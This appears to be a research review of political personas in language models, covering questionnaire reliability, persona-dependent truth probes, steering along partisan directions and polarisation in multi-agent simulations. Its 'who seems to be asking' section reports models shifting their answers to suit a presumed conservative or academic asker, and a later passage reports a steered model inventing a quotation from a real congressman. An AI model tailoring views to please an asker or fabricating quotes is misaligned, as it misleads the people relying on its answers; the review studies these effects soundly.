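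Forced answers also changed with the wording of the prompt. Mistral 7B's score moved from −3.6 to −6.0 on the economic axis when the prompt asked how it "perceives" a statement instead of for its "perspective". Some differences between paraphrases were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart.

Röttger and colleagues also had two models, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about each statement. On roughly a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed in their multiple-choice answers but mostly disagreed in their written ones. They never switched the other way. The written answers were generally further to the economic right and more libertarian. This is the pattern one would expect if the models had simply become more likely to disagree with any statement, so a change of format may look like a change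 of ideology.

Those models date from 2023, and newer ones are easier to test. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared multiple-choice and free-text answers from recent models. In the seven with downloadable weights, scores from the two formats correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the issue in 70.6% of matched cases, so the formats are far from interchangeable. Yet politically loaded words and assumptions moved all ten models in the expected direction in both formats. Loaded words affected multiple-choice answers more than free text in nine of the ten models, while loaded assumptions affected free text more in eight, so a questionnaire can understate an effect as well as exaggerate it. The team tested its user profiles only with multiple choice, so it is unknown whether those shifts would carry over to free text.

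Debevc and colleagues had models write an answer in English and then pick the option that matched it. When Qwen models used their "think" mode, which produces reasoning before the answer, their economic scores were 0.33 points further left than without it and varied less between prompts. Compared with direct multiple choice, written answers with this reasoning were 1.9 points further left and 1.5 points more libertarian, although only 12 prompts per model matched exactly. The two Qwen modes also used different temperature settings, so reasoning may not be the whole cause.

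The most direct challenge to persona research comes from a study of personal values and personality rather than politics. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave eight models standard questionnaires. They then took real requests for advice and opinions, each with five possible replies, and calculated how likely each model was to produce each reply. Human raters had linked the replies to particular values and traits.

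Two questionnaires about the same values or traits ranked them similarly, with average correlations of 0.74 and 0.77, but the correlations between questionnaires and replies were only 0.11 to 0.31. Demographic personas shifted the questionnaire answers as one would expect from real people, but did not shift the replies that way. People's own questionnaire results did predict which of these replies they identified with.

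If ideological personas behaved like this, much of the previous section would only describe how models answer questionnaires. There are reasons to doubt that they do. Ideological personas state values that demographic personas only hint at, and the replies were fixed texts that the models hadn't written. But the finding is a serious reason for caution about the biographies, which also only hint at values.

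Debevc and colleagues offer some evidence from practical tasks, where personas had modest effects. The same eight models judged whether 13,320 posts were hate speech against a given group. Each model's average estimate of the probability of hate speech varied across political personas with a standard deviation of at most 0.13. This average covers all ten target groups, so it would not show whether a persona made a model stricter about attacks on Christians and more lenient about attacks on Muslims. In a second task, the models decided whether 30 debate topics were positive or negative towards their subject. Ideological personas lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points, and the centrist persona lowered it by about 3. With so few topics, the differences between left-wing and right-wing personas mean little.

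*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) raises another doubt about the test. The study gave several models further training on eight datasets and tested the resulting models about 3,000 times, but found that the type of dataset had no significant effect. Either the training did not change the models' politics, or the test did not detect the change.

### What a fixed protocol can still show

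Researchers who use these tests reply that they don't need accurate absolute scores. Bućan and colleagues argue that if every persona answers the same questions in the same format, the differences between personas are informative even when each position is slightly wrong. They also checked that a neutral text as long as their personas did not cause the shift. Bernardelle and colleagues make a similar argument and found that rephrasing their prompts made the scores more variable but largely preserved the pattern across models.

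The argument is sound as long as the test distorts every condition equally, because the differences between conditions then stay the same. But some distortions depend on the prompt. If a persona makes a model more likely to agree with statements, the model will appear to shift politically because the test has a surplus of right-wing and authoritarian statements. Bianchi and colleagues found something like this when they reversed their questions and the apparent political shift changed direction in most models. Comparisons under a fixed protocol therefore need reversed statements and reordered options. Debevc and colleagues' results suggest that large persona effects survive at least the reordering.

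How much a factor seems to matter also depends on what else researchers vary. In Bućan and colleagues' experiment, the choice of model explained less than 3% of the variation in scores. They note that it explained more than 90% in an audit by Sakhawat and colleagues, which varied the questionnaire but not the persona. The two results are compatible because the differences between models are small compared with the gap between a revolutionary persona and a hardline conservative one, but large compared with the effect of switching questionnaires.

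Other researchers have moved away from questionnaires. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries for *Whose Side Are You On?* and asked models to respond to them. Each post came with five multiple-choice prompts and two that asked for a written reply or comment. The team dropped cases in which a model's answers contradicted each other. This makes the remaining stances more trustworthy, but it also removes the cases in which the prompt decides the answer, so the models will look more stable than they are.

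### Who seems to be asking

A questionnaire may also influence the answers by suggesting who wrote it. To test this, Törnberg and Schimmel first gave their six models the three questionnaires with no introduction. They then repeated the 500 Pew questions that most divide Democrats from Republicans, along with the two shorter questionnaires, under six conditions. One condition had no introduction, and the other five each opened with a sentence about who was asking. The questions and options stayed the same throughout. The whole experiment produced 30,990 responses.

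The conservative-Republican opening cut the share of Democratic-leaning answers to 14–43%, while the progressive-Democrat opening raised it only from 70–77% to 85–93%. The conservative opening also moved five of the six models to the right of the midpoint on the Political Compass Test. DeepSeek-R1 went from −1.26 to +0.73 on a scale from −2 to +2, while GPT-4o stayed on the left at −0.50. Törnberg and Schimmel also measured the distance between the models' answers and those of each party's supporters, and by that measure the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left.

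Much of this difference probably arises because the models already sided with Democrats on about three quarters of these questions, which left less room to shift further that way, as with the left-wing personas. A more telling result is that an opening from a university researcher who audits AI changed the share by no more than five points in any model, as would be expected if the models already treated the bare questionnaire as coming from such a person. When asked to describe the likely asker, they named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of 353 answers, and often mentioned the multiple-choice format as the clue.

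This supports the idea that the default lean is partly an adjustment to an imagined academic, but a smaller check counts against that being the main cause. Törnberg and Schimmel presented the 30 most partisan questions as coming from a student, an "ordinary American" or a retiree. The student made no difference. The other two moved the answers to the right, but only about 7% as far as the conservative Republican did. If the lean came mainly from pleasing an academic, replacing the academic with a retiree should have removed more of it. The models may expect retirees to want Democratic answers too, but this is unknown because the researchers asked the models what the asker wanted to hear only under the six main conditions.

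## What changes inside a model when it takes on a political persona?

A political persona could change only the last step, in which the model puts its answer into words, or it could also change earlier calculations, so that the model associates words differently or treats different claims as true. Researchers can't tell which happens from the answers alone, but they can record the model's internal calculations if its weights are public.

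### Activations and directions

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that several of these studies used, has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the list for the final word or part of a word determines what the model is likely to write next.

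Just as two numbers mark a point on a map, 4,096 numbers mark a point in a space that follows the same geometry but is impossible to picture. Moving in one direction through this space often changes meaning in a consistent way. To find the direction from "bad" to "good", researchers can take several pairs of opposites, subtract the negative word's activations from the positive word's, and average the differences.

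Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In two dimensions, the formula is:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (length of a × length of b)

Suppose the direction from "bad" to "good" is (0, 1), pointing up, and the direction from "conservative" to "liberal" is (1, 0), pointing right. Their cosine similarity is 0, so a step towards "liberal" goes no nearer to "good". If a persona turned the liberal direction to (4, 3), which has length 5, the similarity would be 3/5, or 0.6, and a step towards "liberal" would also be a step towards "good". If the persona turned it to (4, −3) instead, the similarity would be −0.6, and the same step would lead towards "bad".

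### A persona in one sentence

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) looked for turns of this kind in *Persona Perspectives*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the system prompt "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or its conservative Republican equivalent. For comparison, they used an empty system prompt and one that asked for a helpful AI assistant. They put 9,493 common words into five short requests, such as a request for a definition, and recorded the activations at the end of each request, three quarters of the way through the model's layers. They then averaged over the five requests to get one point per word for each system prompt.

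The team then built 33 axes, each running between two opposites such as soft and hard. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) had developed this method in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* and found that the relations between such axes match human ratings of words well.

Without a system prompt, a word's closeness to "liberal" had almost no correlation with its closeness to "good" (0.02). Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (0.75). The conservative persona reversed this, so that words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" (0.79). The assistant prompt produced a weak correlation between closeness to "liberal" and closeness to "good" (0.21).

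The axes themselves changed direction with the persona. The cosine similarity between the liberal and good directions was 0.39 under the liberal persona, −0.47 under the conservative one, and close to zero with no system prompt. This is largely the same finding as the correlations between words' positions, because positions on two axes tend to correlate when the axes point the same way.

It is also the least surprising change, since we would expect a partisan to approve of their own side. Other changes were subtler. Under the liberal persona, "collective" pointed towards "strong", "successful" and "good", with similarities of 0.29 to 0.38, while under the conservative persona it was nearly unrelated to them. "Hard", as opposed to "soft", pointed towards "good" under the conservative persona (0.29) but not under the liberal one. Most of the geometry stayed the same under both personas, with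 "lawyer" remaining close to "attorney", for example.

Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven more models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each of the 528 pairs of axes, they subtracted the cosine similarity under the conservative persona from the similarity under the liberal one. These differences had an average correlation of 0.84 between models, so the personas changed models from four families in much the same way.

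### Comparison with partisan text

To check whether the changes resembled real differences between liberals and conservatives, the team trained two sets of word embeddings, one only on liberal news sites, podcasts and campaign emails, and the other only on conservative ones. Each set used about 69 million words or word-like units. Word embeddings are an older and simpler technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, based on the words that appear near it.

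The researchers built the same 33 axes in both sets and calculated the same 528 differences. On average, these differences correlated at 0.64 with those between the two personas. A single sentence in the system prompt therefore moved the models' associations in roughly the same direction as training on one side's texts would have.

A correlation of 0.64 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Some of the match may come from the 32 pairs that include the liberal–conservative axis, where the change was largest and easiest to predict. The team also chose the word-embedding settings after trying several, without preregistering a plan, which may have made the match look slightly better than it is.

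### Does the changed geometry affect answers?

Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether the altered associations influence what the model writes or are only a by-product. They used steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations while it runs. They asked the model whether it associated a word more with one term or its opposite, such as "good" or "bad", while pushing the activations along a different axis, such as soft–hard. If "hard" points towards "good" under the conservative persona, a push towards "hard" should make the answer "good" more likely under that persona. The same push should have little effect under the liberal persona.

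Across 1,056 combinations of a steering axis and a rating axis, the side effects of steering correlated with the similarity between the two axes. The liberal persona's side effects correlated at 0.59 with its own axis similarities and at 0.44 with the conservative persona's. The conservative persona's side effects correlated at 0.74 with its own similarities and at 0.57 with the liberal persona's. These gaps are modest because the two sets of similarities have so much in common. Differences between the personas' axis similarities predicted differences between their side effects, with a correlation of 0.69, which is more telling than the gaps.

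The geometry therefore affects how the model responds to a push. This doesn't show that ordinary answers arise in the same way, because each push was a third as large as the activations and came at the point where the model was about to answer.

### Truth under a political persona and a historical one

Kozlowski and colleagues also examined how personas affect a model's internal measure of truth. A probe is a simple classifier that learns a direction from labelled examples and scores new activations by how far they lie along it. The team trained probes on a model without a persona, using uncontroversial true and false statements from Wikipedia and plainly acceptable and unacceptable actions, then applied the same probes to a model with a persona.

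On ordinary statements, the probes stayed accurate under both personas. The largest drop was from 97% to 88%, for one type of truth probe under the conservative persona. On controversial statements, the readings depended heavily on the persona. For factual claims that liberals tend to endorse, the standard probe's median probability of truth was 86% without a persona, 98% under the liberal persona, and well below 50% under the conservative one. For actions that conservatives tend to approve of, the median probability of being acceptable was 3–21% under the liberal persona and 67–97% under the conservative one, depending on the probe. The political labels are approximate because a language model predicted which side would endorse each statement.

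A study published five months earlier had seemed to support the opposite conclusion. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B the personas of historical figures such as Charles Darwin. They compared false claims that the person would probably have believed, such as that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light, with false claims on similar topics that the person would have rejected.

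With a detailed system prompt, Llama identified itself as the historical figure every time, yet its truth probe still classified the figure's mistaken beliefs as false. The persona had a small effect, as the probe scored those beliefs closer to true than the other false claims for all 15 personas, but still far from true.

Some kinds of training had a larger effect. The table shows results for Llama. Probe scores are scaled so that false statements average 0 and true statements average 1.

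| Training | Rise in truth score of false claims | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training on a written description of the persona's worldview | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful advice that makes a model broadly malicious | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

For the last two columns, the team put a false claim in the model's earlier answer, then either challenged the claim or asked a question that depended on it. Models trained on 300 in-character answers usually retracted the claim, often without dropping the character. The bottom row uses different claims, mainly about atrocities and other harmful subjects. Its truth score covers only denial of atrocities and praise for those responsible, so the first two rows are the fairer comparison. They show that models can play a character about equally convincingly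 and still differ greatly in how firmly they hold to its beliefs.

### Do the two findings conflict?

The findings on settled facts are consistent. Kozlowski and colleagues' probes stayed accurate on ordinary statements, and Sturgeon and colleagues tested only beliefs that modern science rejects. The large shifts occurred only on questions that divide Americans today.

"Contested" here means that many people still dispute the claim, even if the evidence is clear. One of the controversial statements was the false claim that massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election. A model's training data contain many recent texts whose writers sincerely make this claim, whereas almost all modern texts about the aether describe it as a mistake. A conservative persona may therefore draw on a body of text that a Darwin persona mostly lacks. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

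*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that that explanation is complete. The researchers replayed a conversation to Gemma 3 27B in which a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma's truth readings for general science questions held up, but those for questions about chakras reversed. So even when the science is settled, the reading for a claim can reverse if the conversation has already committed the model to a role that asserts it. The biographical prompts in the historical study did not do this. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a clearly fictional story, the readings changed much less.

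The studies also recorded activations at different points. Sturgeon and colleagues took their main readings at the end of the statement, while the model was still processing the user's message. Kozlowski and colleagues took theirs just before the model began to answer, where they found persona effects strongest. When they averaged over all the words of the message instead, the personas changed the axes in almost the same pattern but only about half as much. Activations just before the answer probably reflect what the model is about to write as well as how it represents the statement, so some of the shift in the truth readings may come from the upcoming answer. This can't easily explain the historical result, though, because Sturgeon and colleagues found much the same result when they moved the statement into the model's own turn.

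Neither team can be sure that its probe measures truth. When Lampinen and colleagues told a model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer everything wrongly, a truth direction learned from ordinary questions reversed. The direction had apparently captured which answer was appropriate, and that is normally the true one. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe might track how plausible or likely a statement is. They also found that it failed on chat-formatted text in some of Llama's middle layers, so they relied mainly on a deeper layer.

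Model size is a less convincing explanation. Lampinen and colleagues saw the strongest reversals in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, somewhat weaker reversals in the 12-billion version, and little change in the 4-billion version. But if size were decisive, the 70-billion-parameter Llama in the historical study should have shifted a great deal under a prompt, and it did not. Kozlowski and colleagues' main results also come from a model with only 8 billion parameters.

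On current evidence, a political persona changes a model's representations as well as its words, but selectively. It alters associations with political groups and the treatment of claims that divide them, and leaves most common knowledge alone. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in non-political personas, including a janitor and a dog, which kept many of the default assistant's internal features and added their own mostly in later layers. The cleanest test of the remaining disagreement would present Darwin's beliefs and today's partisan claims to the same model and record both at the same point. Internal readings calibrated on a model without a persona may not carry over to a model with one.

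### Directions that detect or shift a stance

Other researchers have looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents political opinion itself, without using a persona. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) found that models represent similar American political perspectives close together.

A single left–right direction can mix up views on different kinds of issues, so Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, learned separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions in eight models with up to 8 billion parameters. In an early layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing idea, was closely aligned with the one for state authority, which the team classed as right-wing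 (0.85), but this alignment was gone in a late layer (−0.17). The models' probes averaged 92–96% accuracy in identifying the leaning of new statements, but the task was probably easier because GPT-4o had written those statements to express one side or the other.

Pushing a model's internal state along the same directions can change what it writes. When Hu and colleagues asked Mistral 7B about inherited wealth, a push to the left made the answer more critical of inheritance and a push to the right made it more supportive. Stronger pushes also made the text less coherent. In another test, a push to the right moved the model's provisional next word towards a negative view of taxing the rich, but the last two layers replaced that word with the start of a reply calling the question subjective.

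In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) learned a partisan direction from 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, a probe in Llama 3.1 8B could tell which was which about 94% of the time. The model's own answers named the right party for only 64% of tweets, so the model seems to hold more partisan information than its answers show. Some of the gap could arise because the probe learned individual politicians' habits, such as Rand Paul's yearly "Happy Festivus" tweet, which reveal a party without expressing a political view.

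Pushing the model along this direction changed how it completed sentences. Given "Medicare for All would", it praised fairer healthcare after a push to the left and predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a push to the right. The second answer included a quotation attributed to a real Republican congressman, which Tam could not trace and considers invented. But the push failed to produce the expected stance in two of the five political examples that Tam prints. In one, the model still opposed repealing Obamacare after a push to the right. Removing the direction didn't guarantee neutral text either, which matters for proposals to use steering as a remedy for political bias.

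*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compares this model with its base version, from before it was trained as an assistant. The base model often took sides, while the finished one gave balanced answers to all 84 test prompts. Pushing along individual political features changed the base model's text but had almost no effect on the finished model's. Tam concludes that the later training leaves partisan structure in place but disconnects it from the output. In the earlier experiment, however, pushing along the whole partisan direction still changed the finished model's output.

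Tam also suggests that the left lean in other studies may be an artefact of forced-choice questions, since this model stayed neutral when it could answer freely. Kozlowski and colleagues' results for the same model make that less likely. Without a system prompt, the model tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones when the researchers asked whether particular claims were true or told it what they wanted to do. Some of the liberal claims, such as those about climate change, are correct, so agreeing with them isn't always a sign of bias. But the balance Tam observed seems to depend partly on open-ended prompts such as "Abortion access in America should be", which invite a survey of opinions more than a verdict.

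## Do agents playing partisans exaggerate them or drift away from them?

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that answered one question at a time. Agents on a simulated social network also read and respond to what other agents write, sometimes for dozens of rounds. Researchers have found that these agents can distort their personas in two opposite ways. Some exaggerate, sounding more partisan than the people they imitate. Others drift, gradually giving up their persona's position, often for one closer to the model's default lean.

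### Exaggeration in replies on X

In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) compared partisan agents with the people they imitated. They based the agents on 1,186 real users from a public dataset of 21 million interactions on X (formerly Twitter) about the 2024 US presidential election. Each agent replied to the same posts as its human counterpart, so each artificial reply could be compared with a human one. The team used a small and a large model from each of three families: Google (Gemini and Gemma), Mistral, and DeepSeek.

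Each agent received one of two prompts. The minimal prompt described the user's politics with a single number, where −1 meant support for Kamala Harris or Joe Biden and +1 meant support for Donald Trump. The detailed prompt left out the number and supplied the user's names, profile text and 30 past posts. An automatic classifier then labelled every reply, human or artificial, as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral.

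With the minimal prompt, DeepSeek's replies for Republican users were pro-Republican about 45% of the time, and this rose to 95% when the prompt included the users' past posts. But for users whose posts were neutral on average, including them cut the share of neutral replies from 71% to 13%. The model could identify a user's side from the past posts, but it then took sides far more often than the user did.

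In the paper, 48% of the 3,893 human replies were neutral. The larger DeepSeek model's replies were 54% neutral with the minimal prompt, close to the human figure, but less than 8% neutral when it was given the past posts.

To measure this, the team gave each reply a loss:

loss = |C − s| / 2

Here C is the user's usual side and s is the side the reply takes, each −1 for Democratic, 0 for neutral or +1 for Republican. Ideological consistency is 1 minus the average loss. If a Republican user writes half pro-Republican replies and half neutral ones, the losses are 0 and 0.5, so the user's consistency is 0.75. An agent that sounds Republican every time scores 1 but imitates this user poorly. Nudo and colleagues therefore treat scores near 1 as a sign of caricature. When given past posts, the larger Mistral and DeepSeek models showed this caricature most clearly, while the larger Gemini model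 came closest to the users' real behaviour.

Two features of the design probably enlarge the contrast. It describes a user's politics with a decimal number, which is odd, and the small DeepSeek model once responded by discussing how to simulate a user with a standing of −0.64. It also counts a user who attacks both parties equally as neutral, so a partisan reply on that user's behalf isn't always wrong. Neither feature explains why neutral replies almost disappeared across the whole sample.

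The agents exaggerated the style of political posts as well. The larger DeepSeek model included a hashtag in about 71% of its pro-Democratic replies, while people included one in under 4% of theirs. It used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people did, and some campaign hashtags, such as #MAGA, up to 10–15 times as often.

The past posts also made the agents ruder. Nudo and colleagues scored replies from 0 to 1 for toxicity with Perspective, an automatic classifier, and counted scores above 0.6 as toxic. By this measure, about 5% of the human replies were toxic. Agents with the minimal prompt wrote few toxic replies, but with past posts the Google models often exceeded the human rate. The researchers then ranked each reply by toxicity against the 30 posts in its prompt. In most models, the typical reply was more toxic than the user's typical post. The small Google model's replies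 often matched or exceeded the most toxic of the 30 posts.

Nudo and colleagues conclude that models caricature right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. The evidence that this exaggeration is worse for the right is thin, although there is strong evidence that models exaggerate both sides. The paper gives no overall figure for the difference, and some of its counts suggest the opposite. When models were given users' past posts, pro-Democratic replies contained hashtags more often than pro-Republican ones in all six models. The larger DeepSeek model wrote 2,468 pro-Democratic replies, compared with 782 by people, and 1,130 pro-Republican replies, compared with 1,234 by people. These counts don't refute the claim, because they group replies by the side they took rather than by the leaning of the user being imitated.

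### From survey answers to divided networks

Exaggeration also appears when the persona comes from a survey, as Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos found in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026). They used the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running voter survey, and turned each respondent's answers into statements such as "You are a strong Democrat". The survey asks people to rate parties, politicians and groups from 0 to 100. Ratings of 10 or less became "You hate" statements, and ratings of 90 or more became "You love" statements.

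The agents then used a simulated Twitter, where they could repost, share news and follow each other. With the full personas, the network split almost completely by party. The researchers removed the love and hate statements, the party label and the past vote, but kept the respondent's ideology, main concerns and demographic details. Ties between the parties rose to nearly the level on the real Twitter, where one study of the 2012 election found that 33% of liberal users followed conservatives and 20% of conservatives followed liberals. No version of the personas matched every real-world benchmark.

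Removing the partisan statements from the agents' public profiles alone made little difference, so the division came mainly from each agent's own instructions and much less from what it could see about the others. The agents were already polarised when they filled in a questionnaire before the simulation began.

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the cause is salience, or how much a topic matters to someone. A survey makes people give an opinion on everything. A respondent may rate a party at 5 out of 100 and then not think about it for a month, but the persona turns that rating into an instruction that applies to every post. Something similar may have happened in the X study, where every post in the prompt was about the election. Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that a user's general posts might have produced different results. Adding such posts might not be enough, though, because the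 survey-based agents stayed just as polarised when their personas also included non-political preferences.

An agent that exaggerates a party's views can still represent them more accurately than the other party's stereotypes do. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a Democratic and a Republican bot both gave more extreme answers than real partisans to six questions about green consumption. The Republican bot's answers were still much closer to Republicans' actual views than Democrats' guesses were. Democrats tended to think that the average Republican opposed green products, but the average Republican moderately supported them.

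### Drift in debates

In early debate experiments, agents instead drifted away from the partisans they were playing. For *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) used a model to write 40 Republican and 40 Democratic characters, each with a life story and views on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. One character from each party debated a topic with a third agent, which represented the model's default lean and whose entire persona was "You are an American". After each round, every agent rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10, without seeing the others' ratings or its own earlier ones.

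With GPT-3.5, the third agent hardly moved, while the partisans moved towards it. On three topics the third agent's view was closer to the Democrat's, so the Republican moved much further. On illegal immigration the third agent had no clear lean, and both partisans moved towards the middle. The partisans drifted in the same way without the third agent, so its influence alone does not explain the drift. Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B behaved similarly.

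The team then tested whether the default lean was the cause. They had a Republican character answer 100 political questions 20 times each and trained Mistral 7B on the answers. This moved the third agent to the right, along with the debating agents' ratings, even though the debating agents kept their old personas. Training on a Democrat's answers had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the default lean determined where these agents ended up.

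In *Social Bots Meet Large Language Model*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed that agents can drift without reading any opposing argument. They used GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4-Flash, and gave each agent one of five opinions, from left to right, on one of nine topics. The agent then read a persuasive message from another agent with the same opinion and stated its opinion again. On party preference, 44% of neutral agents moved left after a message from another neutral agent. On climate change and same-sex marriage, nearly all did.

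The experiment began with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning agents. By the end, the left-leaning share was larger on nearly every topic, by 11 to 70 percentage points. Right-leaning agents moved further than left-leaning ones. Some movement was inevitable because an agent at either end of the five-step scale can only move inwards, but that would affect both ends equally.

Much of the drift happened before any conversation. When Piao and colleagues asked agents to reflect on their assigned opinion, more than half of the neutral agents and about a quarter of the right-leaning ones moved to the left, so not all of the drift can be called persuasion. These older models often failed to keep an opinion that was simply stated in the prompt when they were questioned again.

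*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, by Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), tests five models (Llama 3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 7B, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 2.5) in longer debates. A Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent argued for ten rounds about a specific question, such as whether gun laws should be stricter. The partisans had to win over the neutral agent. Another model, Mistral 7B, scored each statement from 1 to 7 on how strongly the speaker agreed with a given claim.

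Overall, the Republican agents moved towards the Democrats, who mostly stayed where they were. The neutral agents also changed little and were usually closer to the Democrats. There were exceptions, such as when Llama 3.2 agents debated gun control and the Republican first softened, then became more opposed than before.

Republican agents tended to move towards the Democrats when the researchers announced that it was time for closing statements. Without the announcement, they did so only in the debate on climate change. Part of the apparent drift may therefore come from what a model has learned about closing statements, in which speakers often acknowledge the other side.

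### Do like-minded agents radicalise each other?

People in echo chambers, who discuss politics only with those who agree with them, often become more extreme. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite an experiment in England in which groups made up only of Labour supporters or only of Conservatives became more polarised. But when two of their own Republican agents debated each other, they became more moderate, whether or not the default agent took part, and so did two Democrats.

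Bandaru and colleagues present their results as a challenge to this finding, but the two studies agree about pairs. When two Llama 3.2 agents from the same party debated alone, their views rarely hardened. In the Republican pairs, one agent typically ignored its persona and argued against the other. The studies disagree about groups with a neutral third member, where Bandaru and colleagues found hardening in three of eight combinations of party and topic: Republicans on illegal immigration, and Democrats on gun violence and abortion.

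The most important difference between the studies may be who did the scoring. Taubenfeld and colleagues' agents rated their own views in answer to a separate question, which may bring out the model's default answer even while the agent keeps arguing in character. Bandaru and colleagues' judge scored only what the agents said in the debate. An agent trying to persuade a listener may speak more forcefully each round, and the judge would count this as a stronger opinion. So the agents' rhetoric could become more forceful even as their self-ratings become more moderate. Scoring the same debates both ways would test this.

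The two studies also asked different questions. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked how serious a problem was, while Bandaru and colleagues used a judge to score agreement with narrower claims, such as that immigrants take jobs from Americans. Taubenfeld's team told its third agent only that it was American, while Bandaru's team told its third agent to listen to the others and told the partisans to persuade it. The teams also used different models, and Bandaru's team ran its echo-chamber tests only on Llama 3.2.

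Bandaru and colleagues' evidence for radicalisation is fairly weak. They counted an echo chamber whenever the agents' scores trended away from the midpoint, and this happened on some topics but not others. Their results do show that like-minded agents don't always become more moderate.

Results from larger networks are just as mixed. According to a short review in *Agent-based Modeling* (2026), one team found that networks of agents moved towards consensus unless the researchers induced confirmation bias, a preference for information that fits one's existing views. Another team saw polarisation emerge in networks that thousands of agents had formed themselves.

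### Recent models with and without discussion

In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) tested whether discussion changes the opinions of agents running on recent models. Five agents strongly in favour of government subsidies for electric cars discussed the subject for 20 rounds with five who were strongly against. After each round, the agents answered six questions, three worded for subsidies and three against, and the researchers converted the answers to a score from −1 (against) to +1 (for). In a control condition, the same agents answered the questions for 20 rounds without discussion, so that the researchers could tell which changes in opinion came from the discussion.

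The table shows the spread of final opinions, measured as a standard deviation. Two groups of equal size at −0.7 and +0.7 would have a spread of 0.7.

| Model | Spread without discussion | Spread after discussion | Still on original side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.39 | 90% |
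| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 60% |

Without discussion, every agent in all five models stayed on its original side. With discussion, the two camps stayed apart in GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, but most of the difference between the camps disappeared in Claude Opus 5. Half of the Claude agents moved by more than 0.5 points. Only 60% ended on their original side, while 20% crossed to the other side and the remaining 20% presumably ended exactly in the middle.

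GPT-4.1 agents playing supporters of subsidies became more extreme during the discussion, moving from +0.67 to +0.91. But the model's agents ended even further apart in the control, where they had no discussion. Repeated questioning seems to make their positions more extreme, and discussion seems to reduce this effect slightly.

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also tested milder personas, whose opinions had a spread of 0.47 at the start. When the researchers gave these agents group labels and told them to give more weight to their own group, GPT-4.1's spread rose to 0.58, which the paper describes as outright polarisation. The same caution applies here, because these personas reached 0.60 without any discussion. The labels may only have stopped the discussion from pulling the agents together.

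In another test with the mild personas, each agent chose whom to listen to. GPT-4.1's agents chose others with similar opinions, and their final spread was 0.44, compared with 0.34 when every agent heard all the others. Claude Sonnet 5's agents also preferred similar opinions, but less strongly, while GPT-5.6 Sol's and Claude Opus 5's agents showed no such preference. In this experiment, echo chambers could preserve existing disagreement, but no group became polarised when all its agents started out neutral.

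The team ran each condition only three to five times, and subsidies for electric cars are a narrow test of partisanship. The six models ranked in nearly the same order on a second topic, the four-day week (a correlation of 0.83). The agents did not always drift left. In the mathematical model that best fitted Gemini 3.7 Flash's mild personas, the agents moved towards a point at −0.29, slightly against subsidies.

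### Whose arguments do agents accept?

A persona can affect the other agents in a conversation as well as the agent that adopts it. *From Single to Societal* (Li, Liu and Feng, 2026) measured trustworthiness, or how often an agent without a persona changed its answer to match an agent with one, and insistence, or how often the agent with the persona kept its own answer. The personas were genders and races, not political identities. The researchers had language models write the opening arguments in advance, then changed only the persona attached to them.

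Researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 on science questions and a persuasion task. On average, the gap between the most and least trusted personas was 6.7 percentage points, and the gap between the most and least insistent was 4.7. Male and white personas were generally among the less trusted. In the persuasion task, GPT-4o accepted a white persona's argument 66.4% of the time, at least 9.9 percentage points below the rate for personas of any other race.

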